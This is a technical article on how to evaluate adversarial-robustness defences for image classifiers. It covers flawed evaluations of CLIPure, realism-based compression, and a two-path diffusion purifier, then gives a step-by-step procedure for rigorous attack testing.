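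The first version of the re-evaluation had its own bug. Each stage of the attack measured the perturbation limit from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the changes could grow to ten times the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the mistake. In the corrected version, the attack saves its images and a separate program tests them on the original defence. Zhang and colleagues recommend this separate test for any evaluation.

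### CLIPure's missing gradient

CLIPure protects CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with short captions. CLIP turns images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings, and CLIPure cleans the image's embedding instead of its pixels. Over ten steps, it adjusts the embedding $u$ to raise $s$, a score for how typical the embedding is. CLIPure-Cos computes $s$ from the embedding's similarity to that of an unfinished caption, "a photo of a", while CLIPure-Diff uses a diffusion model. The designers first reported robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 of 91.1% for CLIPure-Cos and 88.0% for CLIPure-Diff.

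Each step and its Jacobian are

$$u' = u + \eta\,\nabla s(u), \qquad J = I + \eta\,\nabla^2 s(u)$$

CLIPure's purification step already contains a gradient, so the attacker has to differentiate that gradient. PyTorch keeps the record needed for this only if the programmer requests it, and CLIPure's designers hadn't. They later acknowledged in an appendix that their attacks had missed the defence's weakness for this reason.

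They then used Square Attack, which needs no gradient, and CLIPure-Cos's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 3.32%. CLIPure-Diff kept 74.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 60% on average across 13 datasets, but BPDA reduced its accuracy to 0.1%. The designers still describe CLIPure-Diff as robust to black-box attacks, which is too generous because Square Attack works poorly against randomised defences and BPDA found adversarial examples for nearly every image. Their comparison with two adversarially trained models also looks doubtful, because the two models have identical clean accuracy on each of the 13 datasets.

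The missing second derivative may not be the whole explanation. If nothing else were wrong, each step's Jacobian would be the identity, which is what BPDA uses, and BPDA succeeded. Something else in the code probably cut off the gradient altogether.

One of the simplest checks had already suggested that the attack wasn't working properly. On a dataset of car photographs, CLIPure-Diff had scored higher at a limit of 4/255 than at 2/255. Every image allowed at the smaller limit is also allowed at the larger one, so a working attack can't do worse at the larger limit. The designers had attributed the result to randomness.

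### A compression defence that stayed harder to attack

Image compression discards fine detail, and some neural compressors generate realistic detail to replace it. *Keep It Real* tested whether this realism makes a defence harder to attack, using CRDR, a compressor with an adjustable realism setting. The table gives accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet images under a PGD attack that uses gradients computed through the compressor. Without an attack, accuracy was 46.14% at low realism and 62.02% at high realism.

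| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% | 8.56% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% | 3.12% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% | 2.42% | 8.86% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% | 1.52% | 6.46% |

Realism did help. At 4/255 and 400 steps, the high-realism version kept 31% of its clean accuracy, compared with 17% for the low-realism one. But most of the study's comparisons used only ten steps. At 8/255, the high-realism version had lost nearly three quarters of its ten-step accuracy by 400 steps, and its accuracy was still falling slowly.

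The study concludes that gradient masking doesn't explain the difference, and some of its evidence supports this. Accuracy fell to 1.30% at a limit of 16/255, and the loss surface was no rougher at high realism than at low. Another result looks like masking but is probably due to unequal step counts. At 16/255, BPDA with an imitation network left 7.98% accuracy after 100 steps, while the real gradient, which should be the stronger attack, left 13.93% after ten. With 100 steps, the real gradient left only 2.54%.

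Other results do suggest some masking. Both versions had a loss surface about six times as rough as the classifier's own. Attacks on the high-realism version worked slightly better with gradients from a medium-realism setting than with its own gradients. When the defence compressed each image several times, the best attack modelled fewer rounds of compression than the defence used.

Repeated JPEG compression shows how large that last effect can be. When the defence applied 50 rounds, an attack that differentiated through all 50 left the model with 67.92% accuracy, while an attack that modelled only one round reduced it to 7.10%. The study had to use a smooth approximation of JPEG's rounding, and the approximation errors probably built up over the 50 rounds.

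CRDR at 4/255 is therefore a better candidate for real, limited robustness than Hyperprior or repeated JPEG. Its 19.22% accuracy under attack is still an upper bound, measured with one kind of attack. When the study put CRDR in front of 11 classifiers that were already robust, accuracy under attack fell for all of them.

### Is a slow attack a form of protection?

Yeh, Yu and Lu designed their defence partly to make attacks take longer. It cleans each image along two linked diffusion paths, and an attacker has to compute gradients through both. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the attack time per image.

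| Attack | DiffPure | Time | Two-path defence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 80.92% | 10 minutes | 81.25% | 1.9 hours |
| PGD | 46.88% | 1 hour | 53.12% | 6.3 hours |

The PGD accuracies correspond to 30 and 34 correct images out of 64, a difference of only four. The clear difference is in time, but a sixfold slowdown is weak protection. It doesn't grow as the attacker gains experience, whereas each extra bit in a cryptographic key doubles the work of guessing it. As with exact gradients, the delay hurts evaluators more than attackers, since a test on 510 images would take about 134 GPU-days.

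An attacker can also cut the time an attack takes, without any change to the defence, by using a surrogate process or faster hardware. The defender, however, spends compute on the second path for every image, including the harmless ones.

Evaluators may also be tempted to accept a weak attack when a stronger one is slow. The two-path defence kept 93.75% accuracy under DiffAttack, which the defence's designers count as a merit. They explain that DiffAttack computes gradients through only one of the paths. If so, the attack was not adapted to the defence, and the figure is weak evidence of robustness. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that their approximate gradients may have overstated the defence's performance.

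### Automating the evaluator's work

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) proposes software that screens a model before running compute-intensive attacks. One of its measures compares the distance between classes in the model's last hidden layer with the spread within each class. This measure took about 12 seconds of GPU time per model, compared with 360 seconds for AutoAttack, and ranked ten robust classifiers in a similar order to AutoAttack (a rank correlation of 0.82).

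The measure is still not a safe way to screen purifiers, because it involves no attack, and a purifier can keep the classes of clean images well apart even when an attacker can defeat it.

A second measure indicates gradient masking when the average gradient is longer than 0.1. This criterion seems backwards for many defences, since a vanished gradient has a length near zero. Talluri reports that the screening detects 92% of masked cases, but chose the threshold to reach that rate on the same 12 cases. An evaluator could use such scores to decide what to examine first, but not as a reason to skip a full attack.

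AI agents could take over more of the work. AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether agents can break published image defences by writing the attack code themselves. According to Talluri's summary, the best agent broke 75% of simplified exercises but only 13% of real implementations, while another model broke 54% and 21%, respectively. Coding agents have improved greatly since, so these scores are a poor guide to what a current agent could break.

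The gap between exercises and real code shows that much of the labour lies in rebuilding the defence. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences they studied as evaluating them. The rest of the work is a loop, in which Tramèr and colleagues read each paper and its code for possible weaknesses, wrote a loss that gradient descent could optimise, ran the attack and used what they learned to try again. An agent can repeat that loop many times at little expense.

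When an AI agent attacks a defence, its successes are easy to verify, because a short program can measure each perturbation and run the defence on the perturbed input. Its failures need as much scrutiny as a person's. An agent that reports high robustness should also have to show that the same attack can find a planted weakness.

### A procedure for evaluators

The following order puts the quick checks first and saves exact gradients for the images that need them.

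1. State the claim to test, including the perturbation limit, what the attacker knows, how many tries the attacker gets and whether the defence takes a vote.
2. On about 100 images, try random noise, transfer from the bare classifier and PGD with a surrogate. If these already refute the claim, exact gradients are unnecessary.
3. Check the gradient code on a shortened purifier, then with forward runs alone. Fix the noise and confirm that the attack gets stronger.
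4. Plant a weakness, and improve the attack until it finds the weakness far more often than random search does.
5. Run the surrogate attack on the full test set. Save the perturbed image for every input, including those where the attack failed.
6. Score the saved images over several fresh runs, so that one lucky error doesn't count as a break. Attack the remaining images with exact gradients and checkpointing.
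7. On a sample of those images, double the steps and the random runs until accuracy stops falling. Raise the perturbation limit and confirm that accuracy drops towards zero.
8. Try attacks that fail in different ways, such as a gradient-free attack, a shorter surrogate, and a copy of the defence without its most awkward component. If any of them breaks many images that the exact gradient missed, return to step 3.
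9. Give all the saved images to a separate program that measures each one's distance from the original and runs the unmodified defence with new noise.

The report should give clean and robust accuracy under the same scoring rule, along with the number of images and the resulting uncertainty. It should explain how the attack computed its gradient, including how many denoising steps it differentiated through and how many random runs it averaged over. It should also give the number of attack steps, the computing time and the result of each check, including any that failed. Publishing the code, the model and the saved images lets others repeat the scoring without rerunning the attack. If exact gradients took too much computation, the evaluator should say so beside the robust accuracy figure and label the figure an upper bound from an approximate attack.
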